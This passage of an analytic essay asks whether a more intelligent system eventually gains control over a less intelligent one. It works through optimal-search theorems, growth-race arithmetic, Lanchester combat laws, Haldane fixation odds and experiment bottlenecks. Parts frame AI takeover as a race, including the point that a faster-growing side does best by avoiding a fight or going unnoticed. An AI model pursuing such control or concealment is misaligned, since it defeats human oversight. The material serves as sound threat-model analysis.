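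- It spends the remaining 80% running the program with the lowest time limit so far. It tries one step, then two, then four, and keeps doubling, so that it can switch if a faster program turns up.

If p is any program with such a proof, and t is its proven time limit for a given input, Hutter's program finishes within

5t + d × (the time needed to calculate t) + c

where d and c depend on p but not on the input. For many problems t is easy to calculate, and with large enough inputs the middle term and c become negligible. Hutter's program then takes at most about five times as long as the limit for the best method. He gives the example of multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers. The standard method takes about 2n³ steps, and mathematicians know of one that takes some multiple of n²·⁸¹. If there is a provable method that takes only a multiple of n² log n, Hutter's program is already within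 a factor of five of it on large enough tables, even though nobody has discovered the method.

The problem is that c can be enormous, because the program has to go through the shorter proofs before it reaches the right one, and the number of candidates doubles with each extra bit of length. If the shortest useful proof is 1,000 bits long, c is above 10³⁰² by Hutter's formula, even before counting the time needed to check each proof. Hutter calls his bounds on the constants "tremendous" and offers the result partly as a warning against ignoring constants.

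Suppose David runs Hutter's program, while Charlotte is intelligent enough to always know the fastest provable method. In the limit, Charlotte is about five times faster, so David could overtake her with six times as many computers. But on any problem they could both finish in practice, Charlotte wins easily, because David's program would still be searching through proofs when she finished. Here the more intelligent side wins early and the less intelligent side can win in the long run, which is the reverse of the usual picture.

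Warren Smith (2006) reached a similar result in *Mathematical definition of “intelligence” (and consequences)* for intelligence tests in which one program sets an endless series of problems and another marks the answers. He describes a test-taker that keeps searching through all possible rival programs, tries them on the past problems, and answers each new problem with the one that would have scored best so far. In the long run, this test-taker scores at least as well as any particular rival that runs in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size), and it uses at most a constant factor more computing time than that rival.

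Smith's test-taker has the same weakness as Hutter's program. It can take time proportional to 2ᴸ to find a rival whose code is L bits long. Smith argues that this delay is unavoidable in the worst case, because a much faster search would find the secret keys of ciphers like AES, a widely used encryption standard. That argument depends on the unproved assumption that nobody can break such ciphers much faster than by trying every key.

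Smith also concludes that any two test-takers of this kind can simulate each other. One may take an enormous but fixed amount of time to find the other's program, but after that it is slower only by a factor that can be made arbitrarily close to 1. Neither has a long-run (asymptotic) advantage, so which succeeds first depends entirely on the constants.

A general learner can still have an advantage over a narrow one in the long run. For example, a program that always gives the same answer falls further and further behind Smith's test-taker on most tests. But if humans and AI systems are both general in this sense, these theorems give no reason to expect the gap between them to grow without limit. It is uncertain whether people are general in this sense, since nobody can run every program of even 400 bits. The theorems also apply only to certain kinds of problem. Hutter concedes that his theorem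 doesn't help at all with poorly specified problems, which would include most of politics and war. Smith's test-taker can also fail for as long as it needs to, because it only loses points for wrong answers.

### Curiosity and fatal traps

Wrong answers can be fatal in the real world. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines how this affects an agent that is sure to act optimally eventually. The agent collects rewards as in Legg and Hutter's measure, here between 0 and 1 at each step. The value of its position is the average reward it can expect from then on, with earlier rewards counting more.

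An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer program could describe, the gap between the value it achieves and the best value available from its current position shrinks to zero with probability 1. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes a theoretical agent called Inq, which explores more when it expects to learn more, and proves that Inq meets this standard if it doesn't look too far ahead. Because the standard considers only what is achievable from the agent's current position, an agent that has fallen into a pit it can never leave counts as optimal if nothing it could do there would earn more.

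Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, such an agent either gets destroyed or loses the ability to get itself destroyed. They call the second outcome incapacitation. The proof relies on the following conditions:

- The agent's guarantee covers every computable environment, and its real environment is one of them. The environment never resets after a mistake.
- The real environment satisfies what the paper calls the No Heaven Assumption: no course of action leads to a value that approaches 1, which would mean nearly maximal reward forever.
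- Destruction counts as accessible only if some recognizable kind of situation comes up infinitely often, and a fixed, computable course of action lasting k steps would destroy the agent from there with at least some fixed probability ε. If this stops being true, destruction has become inaccessible.

The first step in the argument is that the agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose it has pressed a strange button nine times with bad results and never presses it again. Another possible environment behaves in exactly the same way, except that the tenth press brings maximal reward forever. The agent can't tell the two environments apart without pressing the button again. If it is in the second one, it stays far below the best available value forever, which contradicts its guarantee. It therefore has to press the button a tenth time, and by the same argument an eleventh.

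The agent keeps trying things, including whatever could destroy it. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being fatal, its chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is about 1 in 22,000, and with unlimited attempts it falls to zero. A slightly weaker theorem covers agents that become optimal only on average over time. In that version, the dangerous situation has to make up a lasting share of the agent's experience. All the asymptotically optimal agents that the paper reviews keep trying things in this way, so the result applies to them even without the No Heaven Assumption.

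The word "incapacitated" may make the result sound worse than it is. An agent that had removed every lethal danger from its surroundings would count as incapacitated, because it could no longer destroy itself, but few people would call that a defeat. Cohen and colleagues reply that for an advanced agent in the real world, being unable to reach any fatal situation implies a huge loss of ability, and they compare it to a mental hospital that doesn't let patients have pens. Their reply seems right for a person on Earth, but less clearly right for a system powerful enough to make its surroundings safe. The theorem also gives no timescale, so the agent might last for billions of years before it is destroyed or incapacitated.

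An intelligent agent can avoid this outcome by giving up the guarantee. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, chooses whatever looks best given its beliefs, and it may stop exploring. In the paper's example, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A risky action gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, and the agent initially believes there is a 50% chance that the date never comes. Trying the risky action at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the date never comes rises to 102/103. Another try would then have an expected value below 0.46, so the agent sticks with the safe action. If the risky action starts giving rewards at step 200, the agent never finds out, and from then on it gets half the reward it could.

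Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human. Mentee learns to do at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. But this guarantee is weak if the mentor performs poorly, and the mentor has to be careful enough not to cause the disasters the agent is trying to avoid.

The theorem matters for the long-run claim because an agent that performs perfectly in the limit may lose nearly everything on the way there. A more cautious rival that never learns the best strategy could outlive it and keep control of the environment. However, the paper doesn't model a rival. It also doesn't show that intelligence is a disadvantage, since most people would consider an agent that stops pressing a button that might kill it smarter than one that keeps pressing it.

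### Steering the Game of Life

No one has proved how much intelligence it takes to control a large environment from a small start. Alex Flint tried to study the question in a post about the Game of Life, a simulated world with simple laws of physics. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbors are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. Even with these simple rules, people have built working computers out of patterns of cells.

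Flint imagines a board of 10³⁰ by 10³⁰ cells. A designer chooses the starting pattern of a 10²⁰ by 10²⁰ square in one corner, and the rest of the board starts at random. The designer wants the whole board to look like a smiley face after 10⁶⁰ steps. The corner covers only one part in 10²⁰ of the board, so if this is possible, the starting pattern of a tiny region can determine what happens everywhere else.

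No pattern could succeed every time. One commenter pointed out that the rest of the board might be empty except for a copy of the designer's pattern in the opposite corner, rotated by 180 degrees. The board would then look the same upside down at every later step, so it could never form a smiley face. Flint therefore asks only that the pattern work on at least 99% of random boards. The corner also has far fewer possible starting patterns than the board has final ones, so most final pictures are out of reach. For this reason, the target has to be simple and the result only has to come close to it.

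Random boards are unlikely to contain intelligent rivals. A given pattern of n cells has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of appearing at any particular spot, and the board has about 10⁶⁰ spots. A designer can expect to find any given pattern of up to about 199 cells, roughly a 14-by-14 square, which is almost certainly too small to do anything clever. The main obstacle is the debris that random regions soon settle into, a scatter of small patterns that stay still or blink, which players call ash. Even one stray cell can wreck a delicate machine. When Flint posed the problem, nobody knew a reliable way to clear ash. Later experiments by Game of Life enthusiasts, some from October 2021, made a working cleaner look much more likely but didn't prove that one exists.

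Flint guesses that any pattern able to control a region much larger than itself must work by perceiving, thinking and acting in a way that people would recognize as AI. He calls this the AI hypothesis. He counts a pattern as in control only if it could arrange the region into any simple shape, which rules out things like exploding stars.

Several commenters disagreed, arguing that ash looks much the same everywhere, so a method that clears it in one place should work across the whole board. The designer might need great ingenuity to find that method, but could then build it into the starting pattern, which would repeat it without learning anything. One commenter sketched a plan in which the pattern builds walls around the ground it has cleared and sends out moving sensors to identify and take apart each kind of debris. The commenter compared this to the scripted opponents in an ordinary video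 game.

Flint replied that matter is also spread fairly evenly through the real universe, yet a small device that rearranged the cosmos would seem to need something like AI. The response was that the universe is even only on the largest scales. At smaller scales it contains stars, planets and raindrops, and intelligence is valuable because it can deal with such variety. A random board has no such variety between its small debris and the uniform whole.

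This reply explains more than Flint's hypothesis, since it ties the amount of intelligence a controller needs to how varied its surroundings are. It also fits Touchette and Lloyd's reset button, which works without observation when the same action suits every case. Flint has a partial defense, because a pattern with sensors that sort debris is, in a loose sense, perceiving and acting. But he said he sees no difference in kind between trees, bacteria, humans and future AIs, since all start small and grow in impact. If bacteria count as AI-like, the hypothesis is much easier to defend but no longer implies that the winner has to be intelligent in the ordinary sense.

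A working smiley-face pattern would show that a system can start small and still eventually gain control, which is part of what the long-run claim requires. If the pattern worked by mindlessly repeating one cleaning routine, it would not show that intelligence gives an advantage. A designer could add more varied obstacles to the board and check whether a fixed routine still succeeds.

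## When does a head start in resources beat a faster-growing rival?

None of these theorems shows how long a head start protects a less intelligent system. That depends on how fast each side grows, and the simplest way to study it is a race in which each side grows at a constant percentage rate. The numbers that follow are made up for illustration.

System A is more intelligent and grows at rate gA. System B grows at a lower rate, gB, but starts with R times as much. If A starts with 1 unit of resources, then after t years A has e^(gA × t) units and B has R × e^(gB × t), where e is about 2.718. These are equal when (gA − gB) × t equals the natural logarithm of R, so the crossover time is

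t = ln(R) / (gA − gB)

Suppose gA is 1 a year and gB is 0.5, so that A grows about 2.7-fold each year and B about 1.6-fold. If B starts with 1,000 times as much, A catches up after 13.8 years. A millionfold head start only doubles the wait, to 27.6 years, because the wait is proportional to the logarithm of the head start. This is why proponents of the long-run claim can treat even a huge head start as only a delay.

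A decisive threshold changes the result. Let it be M times B's starting stock. B reaches it after ln(M) / gB years, while A has to grow by a factor of R × M, which takes ln(R × M) / gA years. B therefore gets there first when

R > M^(gA/gB − 1)

With the same growth rates and M = 100, the exponent is 1, so B needs more than a hundredfold head start.

| B's head start (R) | A draws level with B | A reaches the threshold | B reaches the threshold | Winner |
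|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.6 years | 6.9 years | 9.2 years | A |
| 100 | 9.2 years | 9.2 years | 9.2 years | Tie |
| 1,000 | 13.8 years | 11.5 years | 9.2 years | B |

The head start B needs depends heavily on how much faster A grows. If A grew four times as fast as B, B would need a millionfold head start to win. If A grew only 10% faster, B could win by starting with about 60% more resources than A. The head start also depends on how much B has to grow to secure control. When A grows twice as fast as B, B needs roughly a tenfold head start if it has to grow tenfold, and a ten-thousandfold head start if it has to grow ten-thousandfold.

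A small advantage in growth rate can take an extremely long time to pay off. *Overcome Competitive Exclusion in Ecosystems* (2018) recounts an argument by the ecologist Garrett Hardin about a species that doubles 1.01 times in the period in which its competitor doubles once. The slower species' population shrinks towards zero as a fraction of the faster one's. But if the slower species starts out 1,000 times as numerous, the faster one needs 997 periods to catch up, and by then each would have more than 10³⁰⁰ members, far more than the about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

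The faster-growing species can still win on a full planet if individuals keep dying and others take their places. Its numbers then rise by about 0.7% per period relative to its competitor's, even though the total stays the same. So once an environment is full, a growth advantage helps only if resources keep passing from one holder to another. If B never gives up what it occupies, filling the environment is itself a decisive threshold.

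### Growth that slows down or speeds up

Constant-percentage growth is a special case of dx/dt = g × xᵖ, where x is a side's stock of resources, dx/dt is the speed at which it grows, g is a constant and p determines how that speed depends on the size of the stock. The percentage growth rate is g × x^(p − 1), so as a side expands, the rate falls if p is below 1, stays the same if p is 1 and rises if p is above 1. In *Exponential growth for self-reproduction in a catalytic reaction network*, Kamimura and Kaneko (2017) review how competition turns out in each case, following work by the chemists Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster. They call the outcome survival of everyone when p is below 1, survival of the fittest when p is 1 and survival of the first when p is above 1.

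Growth slows when a side can only expand at its edges. In Kamimura and Kaneko's simulations, crowded molecules form a cluster and copy themselves mainly at its rim, because there is no free space inside. On a flat surface this gives p = 1/2, and the number of molecules grows with the square of time. If both sides grow this way, the ratio of A's stock to B's settles at (gA/gB)^(1/(1 − p)), whatever the head start. With p = 1/2 and gA twice gB, A ends up with four times as much as B. B, the less intelligent side, loses its lead but keeps a fifth of the total forever.

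The equation overstates how easily a rare competitor survives, because the competitor's percentage growth rate rises without limit as it becomes rarer. Kovács, Barabás and colleagues (2026), in *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators*, modeled the chemistry in more detail. In their model, strands of genetic material tend to pair up with their own copies, and paired strands can't replicate. A rare strand seldom finds a partner, so it grows at its full speed, but that speed is finite. If that speed is too slow to replace the strands that flow out of the system, that type dies out.

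Kovács and colleagues also added a type whose strands don't pair up again after separating, so it grows exponentially. Whenever conditions allow a larger total population, this type takes the entire increase. It can become far more common than its competitors even if it copies itself more slowly, so a better growth law can matter more than a higher rate. But *On the exclusion of exponential autocatalysts by sub-exponential autocatalysts* (2023) shows that an exponential grower can't invade if the established species leaves too little of the resource they share.

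When p is above 1, a side grows faster in percentage terms as it gets larger. *The monetary growth order* (2012) gives an example from the mathematician Vito Volterra, who argued in 1938 that a sexually reproducing population can't have a constant basic growth rate, because males and females have to find each other, which is easier in a larger population. In the equation for this kind of growth, size reaches infinity after a finite time, so in practice something runs out first.

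In this case B can pull away for good, provided that

R^(p − 1) > gA/gB

This is the condition for B to start with the higher percentage growth rate. If it does, its lead widens, which raises its growth rate further relative to A's. With p = 1.5 and gA four times gB, B needs more than 16 times A's resources. If resources are measured in units of A's starting stock, and gA is 1 and gB is 0.25, A's equation reaches infinity after 2 years. B's equation reaches infinity after 1.6 years if B starts with 25 times A's resources, but after 2.7 years if it starts with 9 times.

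A late arrival has little chance under this law. According to the encyclopedia entry *Hypercycle*, this applies to hypercycles, networks of molecules that help each other replicate, which grow with p = 2. Once one hypercycle dominates, a newcomer can hardly replace it, even with a much higher growth constant. A newcomer that makes up 1% of the population needs a growth constant more than 99 times the incumbent's for its share to rise.

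Believers in an intelligence explosion expect growth to accelerate as AI systems reinvest their gains, which corresponds to p above 1. A large enough head start then becomes permanent, which is a problem for the claim that greater intelligence wins in the long run. When both sides follow the same law, A's share approaches 100% from every starting point only if p is 1.

The claim is much stronger if intelligence improves the growth law itself. Suppose B keeps growing exponentially at 0.5 a year, while A has gA = 1 and p = 1.5. Under its equation, A's resources reach infinity after two years, however large B's head start is. B can therefore reach the threshold first only if it starts with more than about 37% of the resources it needs.

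### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Tom Davidson applies the case of accelerating growth to nations in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Countries have recently grown roughly exponentially, so if the US economy is eight times the size of Britain's and both grow at the same rate, it stays eight times the size. Davidson expects this to change after artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI and robots that automate mental and physical work, because a country could then turn output into more labor, which would produce more output. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

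His illustration uses p = 2 and gives every country the same growth constant, so the largest economy eventually produces almost everything. This happens even if no country is more intelligent than another. Under the same equation, a country with a third of the leader's output would need a growth constant more than three times as high to avoid falling behind.

Trade increases the share of world output a country needs to stay ahead, because countries that trade freely grow as one economy. The US produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could form a bloc and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to prevent this. The US and its allies together already exceed that share, and he thinks the US might reach it alone through its lead in AI. He points to Britain, whose share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution,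 and estimates that a similar rise would take the US to about 70%.

Every country depends on trade, especially for advanced chips, but Davidson doesn't think this would stop a determined leader. If a break in trade cut every country's output to a third, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half. He considers copying a more serious obstacle, because the leader has to invent each new technology while other countries can buy the product and take it apart. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, so foreign factories might build most of the new robots. Davidson tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

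In a discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that copying happens at human speed. If AI made one country progress a hundred times faster than normal, its rivals would still need months or years to take a product apart and reproduce it, by which time it would be obsolete. Someone replied that rivals would have AI too, which should speed up copying about as much as invention. Both agreed that a rival whose AI was six months behind might copy too slowly to keep up, but they disagreed about whether it would have time to recover later.

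The speed of progress matters because it determines how large a lead a given lag produces. If a rival reproduces the leader's technology after L years, and the leader's productivity grows at rate g, the leader is ahead by at most a factor of e^(g × L). With g at 0.03 a year (about 3% growth) and a ten-year lag, that factor is about 1.35. If g rose to 10 a year, a lag of only six months would give a factor of about 148. Both factors stay constant over time, but a 148-fold lead may well be enough to cross a decisive threshold.

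Davidson also considers a single company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI. If it acquired $1 trillion of machinery and buildings and doubled them every month for nine months, it would have $512 trillion, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. He first thought this unlikely because he expected that, soon after AGI, such capital would take about a year to double, which would give the company only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later found fast enough doubling more plausible if AI software had already improved itself dramatically.

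### Fighting while outnumbered

Davidson leaves out war, but a side that expects to lose the race might attack while it is still ahead. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester devised the standard simple models of such a fight during the First World War. As MacKay (2005) explains in *Lanchester combat models*, the best-known one assumes that every unit can aim at any enemy unit. If each of A's units destroys a enemy units per hour, and each of B's destroys b, then

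dA/dt = −b × B and dB/dt = −a × A

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that a × A² − b × B² stays the same throughout the battle. If it is positive, only B can run out of units, so A wins. A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers, because a larger force does more damage and loses a smaller fraction of itself with each hit. To win, a side outnumbered three to one needs units more than nine times as effective. At exactly nine times, as *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) points out, both sides dwindle to nothing together.

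Under Lanchester's linear law, threefold effectiveness is enough. The law applies when soldiers fight hand to hand and only a few can reach the enemy at once, or when both sides fire blindly into an area. With blind fire, a larger force also gives the enemy more targets, which cancels part of its advantage in numbers.

These laws make the early years of the race dangerous for A. If B starts with 1,000 times as many units, A needs a million times B's effectiveness to match it under the square law. After five years of growth, B's lead has fallen to 82 to 1, and A needs about 6,700 times B's effectiveness. B's best strategy is therefore to attack immediately, while A's is to avoid a fight or go unnoticed.

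A more intelligent side might also choose how it fights. In MacKay's example, an army is outnumbered two to one, but its units are three times as effective. It loses an all-out battle, because three is less than two squared. If it can split the enemy into two equal halves and fight them one after the other, it wins with nearly 60% of its force left. By the same arithmetic, a side outnumbered three to one needs only threefold effectiveness if it can fight the enemy in three equal parts, one after another. MacKay adds that a few very advanced units facing a crowd may fight something closer to a linear-law battle at first, since most of the crowd can't use its weapons against them, but they may still lose in the later stages.

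Lanchester's laws fit some real battles but fail badly on others. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 reanalysis of the Battle of Iwo Jima in which the square law had an R² of 0.99, meaning it accounted for 99% of the variation in the data. But the linear law had an R² of 0.90, and a "logarithmic" law, in which a side's losses depend on its own numbers, not the enemy's, had one of 0.94. Because all three laws fit the battle so well, it is weak evidence for which one is right.

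The Battle of Kursk, a huge tank battle between Germany and the Soviet Union in 1943, is a harder test of Lanchester's laws. *Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) reports that one earlier analysis, which counted only troops in action each day, gave an R² of 0.62 for the linear law, 0.54 for the logarithmic law and 0.29 for the square law. Another analysis, *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004), gave about 0.1 for all three. It concluded that none of the laws fits Kursk or the Ardennes particularly well and that it hardly matters which one an analyst uses.

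Pincombe and colleagues found a likely reason. From the fourth day of the data onward, the amount of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired was unrelated to the number of German soldiers fighting, whereas under the laws more soldiers means more fire. Commanders also send more troops where they expect more resistance, so the effects of the two sides' numbers are hard to separate. Johnson and MacKay (2011), in *Lanchester models and the battle of Britain*, found that the best fit tied both sides' daily losses to the number of German flights, whereas under the square law German losses would have depended on the number of British flights.

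The larger force doesn't reliably win battles. Fain (1977), in *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare*, examined 60 engagements from the Italian campaign of 1943–44, most of them two or three days long, and compared them with an earlier study of battles from 1618 to 1905. The ratio of forces wasn't a good predictor of success in either set. When Fain fitted a general form of Lanchester's equations to the data, the result, taken literally, implied that troops become more deadly as they suffer casualties. Circumstances mattered more than numbers; defenders in fortified positions, for instance, killed at almost three times the rate of their attackers.

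The ninefold and threefold figures therefore help explain why the conditions of a fight matter, but they are not useful for forecasting its outcome. Since numbers fail to predict victory, intelligence could also affect who wins, through the choice of tactics. So could luck, to which *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) attributes much of the gap between Lanchester simulations and the historical record.

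### Bad luck at the start

Luck matters most when a superior competitor is rare. In the race, A's single unit of resources grows smoothly, but a new kind of organism or machine may begin as one copy that an accident can destroy. Population geneticists estimate the odds of success with a rule named after J. B. S. Haldane. In a large population of constant size, a single new variant with a small reproductive advantage s has about a 2s chance of surviving and taking over. A variant with a 5% advantage therefore succeeds only about 10% of the time.

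A new variant with a small advantage usually disappears within a few generations. If it leaves 1.05 offspring on average, and the number follows a Poisson distribution, it has a 35% chance of leaving none. Each of its offspring faces nearly the same odds. Joshi, Halder and colleagues (2026) note in *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* that these early losses keep the chance of success low even in an infinitely large population. Once the variant is common, its advantage almost guarantees that it will win.

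Early extinction is more likely when the number of offspring varies widely between individuals. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives the chance of success as twice the reproductive advantage divided by the variance in the number of offspring. In the standard case the variance is about 1, so a 5% advantage gives about a 10% chance of success. If the variance were 5, because most individuals left no offspring and a few left many, the same advantage would give only a 2% chance.

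A large advantage makes a variant less likely to die out, but doesn't guarantee its survival. In simulations of a population of 250,000, *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* finds that a variant with a small advantage s succeeds with a probability of about 2s, as Haldane's rule predicts, but that the probability is below 2s for larger advantages. Even a variant that leaves two offspring on average, twice as many as its competitors, dies out about 20% of the time. Joshi and colleagues show that the chance of success can be higher than Haldane's rule implies if the variant's spread allows the whole population to grow.

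If superior rivals keep appearing, their bad luck protects an incumbent only for a while. When each rival has a 10% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 22 separate arrivals succeeds is about 90%. A variant that starts with 50 copies instead of one has a better than 99% chance of succeeding. But the delay may be long enough for B to reach the threshold, which takes 9.2 years in the race with M = 100. If one superior rival appeared each year, there would be a 39% chance that the first nine all failed.

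Haldane's rule fits software less well than it fits organisms. The owner of a promising program can make thousands of copies before anything goes wrong, so an AI system can skip the stage when one accident would end it. However, the rule also assumes that each copy's fate is independent of the others', and a single flaw or a decision to shut the system down could remove every copy at once.

A head start can also come from chance. Takahashi (2018), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, considers several AI agents with similar physical resources. He argues that being slightly better at predicting the others doesn't immediately let an agent dominate them, because many prediction problems get so much harder with size that extra computing power helps only a little. But an agent that gains a large resource lead by luck might turn it into a decisive advantage before the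 others catch up, which he calls a "frozen accident".

### Theft, allies, copying and learning

The race also assumes that each side gains resources only through its own growth, but a small theft can reverse the result. Suppose B starts with 1,000 units, A starts with 1, and the threshold is 100,000. Without theft, B wins by more than two years. If A steals 1% of B's stock on the first day, A has 11 units and B has 990. A then reaches the threshold after 9.1 years, just ahead of B at 9.2.

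An ally with 10 units would help A just as much if A could make the ally's resources grow as fast as its own. Gaining allies may depend on intelligence, but it also depends on what A can offer and whether anyone trusts it. Other parties could just as easily join B, and they would have a reason to if they feared A's rapid growth.

Whether an early victory by B would last also depends partly on whether B could steal A's methods or copy its whole strategy. Growth depends partly on techniques, which can spread more easily than land or factories. Suppose B starts at half of A's growth rate but learns from A, so that the gap between their growth rates, initially 0.5 a year, halves every three years. A's resources relative to B's would then grow by a factor of only 8.7 over all future time. If B, the less intelligent side, had a tenfold head start, it would stay ahead forever, even though A grew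 faster every year.

Learning could equally favor A. Suppose both sides start with a growth rate of 0.5 a year. B's rate stays constant, while A learns from experience and adds 0.2 to its rate each year. Even if A starts with a thousandth of B's resources, it reaches the threshold after 8.5 years, eight months before B.

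## Which obstacles does more intelligence not remove?

All of these races take A's growth rate as given. But A might slow to B's pace if it meets obstacles that better thinking doesn't remove. Experiments take time, chaotic systems can't be predicted far ahead, and some problems need more computation than anyone has. These obstacles hold back both sides, so they don't obviously favor B. The long-run claim is in doubt only if they cap A's advantage, so that extra intelligence eventually adds no more control. If they only delay A, the claim still holds, but B has longer to reach the threshold.

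### Waiting for experiments

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, models the first obstacle in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. An agent faces a pool of untested hypotheses. A fraction r of them are productive, which means that confirming one increases what the agent can do. The agent's intelligence is a number β between 0 and 1. With probability β it picks the best hypothesis in the pool, and otherwise it picks one at random. Its chance of picking a productive one is therefore

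β + (1 − β) × r

A test takes the same time whoever runs it. If β₁ is the intelligence of the smarter agent and β₂ that of the other, the smarter agent reaches its next discovery faster by a factor of

(β₁ + (1 − β₁) × r) / (β₂ + (1 − β₂) × r)

With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.1, the speed-up is only 1.7 if half the hypotheses are productive, because random guesses often work. It rises to 0.91/0.19, or about 4.8, if a tenth are productive, and to 8.3 if one in a hundred is. As the productive share r shrinks towards zero, the speed-up approaches a ceiling of 0.9/0.1 = 9. Luuk concludes that this ceiling depends only on the two agents, not on how hard the problem is.

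Luuk then simulated agents working through 100 real hypotheses, some of which they could test only after confirming others. Most settings also included decoys, which never help. A digital test takes 1 unit of time and a physical test takes 100. In two settings, ten of the hypotheses that unlock the most others required authorization, which made testing them 20 times slower in the digital case and five times slower in the physical one. The table shows how long each agent took to finish making discoveries, averaged over 100 runs.

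| Setting | β = 0.1 | β = 0.9 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% known at the start, no decoys | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| 70% known at the start, three decoys per real hypothesis | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital, 10% known, nine decoys per real hypothesis | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with authorization delays | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical, 10% known, nine decoys per real hypothesis | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
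| Physical, with authorization delays | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

Luuk sees a dilemma for anyone who expects a superintelligence to take over within days. Greater intelligence barely speeds up the remaining discoveries if they are easy. It speeds them up a lot if they are hard, but the smarter agent still has to wait for its tests in the physical world. Luuk accepts that this argument is much weaker for software, where a test can take a fraction of a second.

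The authorization delays cut the digital speed-up from 8.6 to 2.8 because they add a similar amount of time to both agents' totals, and the smarter agent's total was already small. The smarter agent now takes five times as long to finish, which might give people time to react. But the delays don't help the less intelligent agent catch up. In a race to a threshold, the gap in time matters more than the ratio, and the delays widen the gap from about 80 units of time to about 95.

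Extra laboratories would help the less intelligent agent more. With r = 0.1, each of its picks has a 19% chance of being productive. If it ran 12 tests at once, with independent picks, it would have a 92% chance of at least one success, slightly better than the smarter agent's 91% from a single test.

### Is the ceiling real?

The ceiling depends on the assumption that the weaker agent, with β = 0.1, picks the best hypothesis outright a tenth of the time, whether the pool holds ten hypotheses or ten billion. This seems unrealistic for very large pools. Luuk cites an estimate that there are about 10³³ drug-like molecules, and a chemist would need exceptional skill to find a useful one among them on every tenth try.

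The speed-up has a ceiling only if β₂ is above zero. If the weaker agent has no skill (β₂ = 0), the speed-up is 0.9/r + 0.1, where r is the share of hypotheses that are productive. That is about 9 when r is a tenth, 900 when it is one in a thousand, and 900,000 when it is one in a million. In Luuk's results, an agent with β close to zero (0.0009) took up to 82 times as long as the one with β = 0.9. It might have taken even longer, but those settings had only 990 untested hypotheses, so even blind search had to end.

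Real researchers probably fall between these cases, with some skill that fades as the search gets harder. Suppose the weaker agent's β starts at 0.1 when r is 0.1 and halves each time productive hypotheses become ten times rarer, while the stronger agent's stays at 0.9. The speed-up is then about 35 when one hypothesis in a thousand is productive and about 290 when one in a million is, and it keeps rising. If both agents' skill faded at the same rate, the speed-up would stay below 9. The model fixes β in advance, so it can't be used to determine which of these is closer to the truth. Much of the long-run claim depends on whether harder problems widen the gap between two minds, which is an empirical question.

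The other strong assumption, as Luuk acknowledges, is that intelligence never makes tests faster or more informative. A smarter agent might build better instruments or test many hypotheses at once. Luuk correctly replies that new methods also need testing, but concedes that later tests could then be much faster. For example, suppose one of 1,000 chemicals is contaminated, and a single test can show whether a mixture contains the contaminant. Testing the chemicals one by one takes about 500 tests on average. Testing half of them together, then half of the suspect half, and so on takes 10. With a million chemicals, the figures are 500,000 and 20. When experimenters can pool samples like this, the advantage of the better method grows without limit as the number of chemicals increases, even though each test takes as long as before.

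Even if there is a limit on how much intelligence speeds up discovery, it wouldn't necessarily limit the advantage in control. In Luuk's simulations, all the agents eventually make roughly the same discoveries, so the smarter agent's lead vanishes at the end. Suppose instead that discoveries never run out and each one increases an agent's resources by 1%. If the smarter agent, A, makes 8.6 discoveries a year and B makes one, A catches up in about 91 years even if B starts with 1,000 times its resources. If A makes only 2.8 a year, it takes about 386 years. The limit only delays A in this case, because A's resources still grow at a faster rate than B's. If each discovery added a fixed amount of resources instead, A would never have more than 8.6 times as much as B.

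Discoveries may also get harder to make. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. US regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Thorstad argues that the difficulty comes from the problems rather than the researchers, so AI systems would face it too.

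When each discovery is harder than the last, the system that has made more discoveries slows down more, because its rival still has easier ones left to make. Suppose B's first discovery takes one year, its second takes two, its third takes three and so on, while A makes each one 8.6 times as fast. A then makes only about 2.9 times as many discoveries as B in the same period. If each discovery still adds 1%, A overcomes B's thousandfold head start after roughly 65,000 years. A's lead still grows without limit, so the long-run claim is true here, but it doesn't help predict what will happen over any period that people might plan for.

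Thorstad also describes bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of the steps in a process can be sped up and the rest can't, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. A project with nine years of thinking and one year of unavoidable experiments still takes at least a year, however fast the thinking becomes. But a smarter team might reach the same goal with fewer experiments.

### Chaos and forecasting

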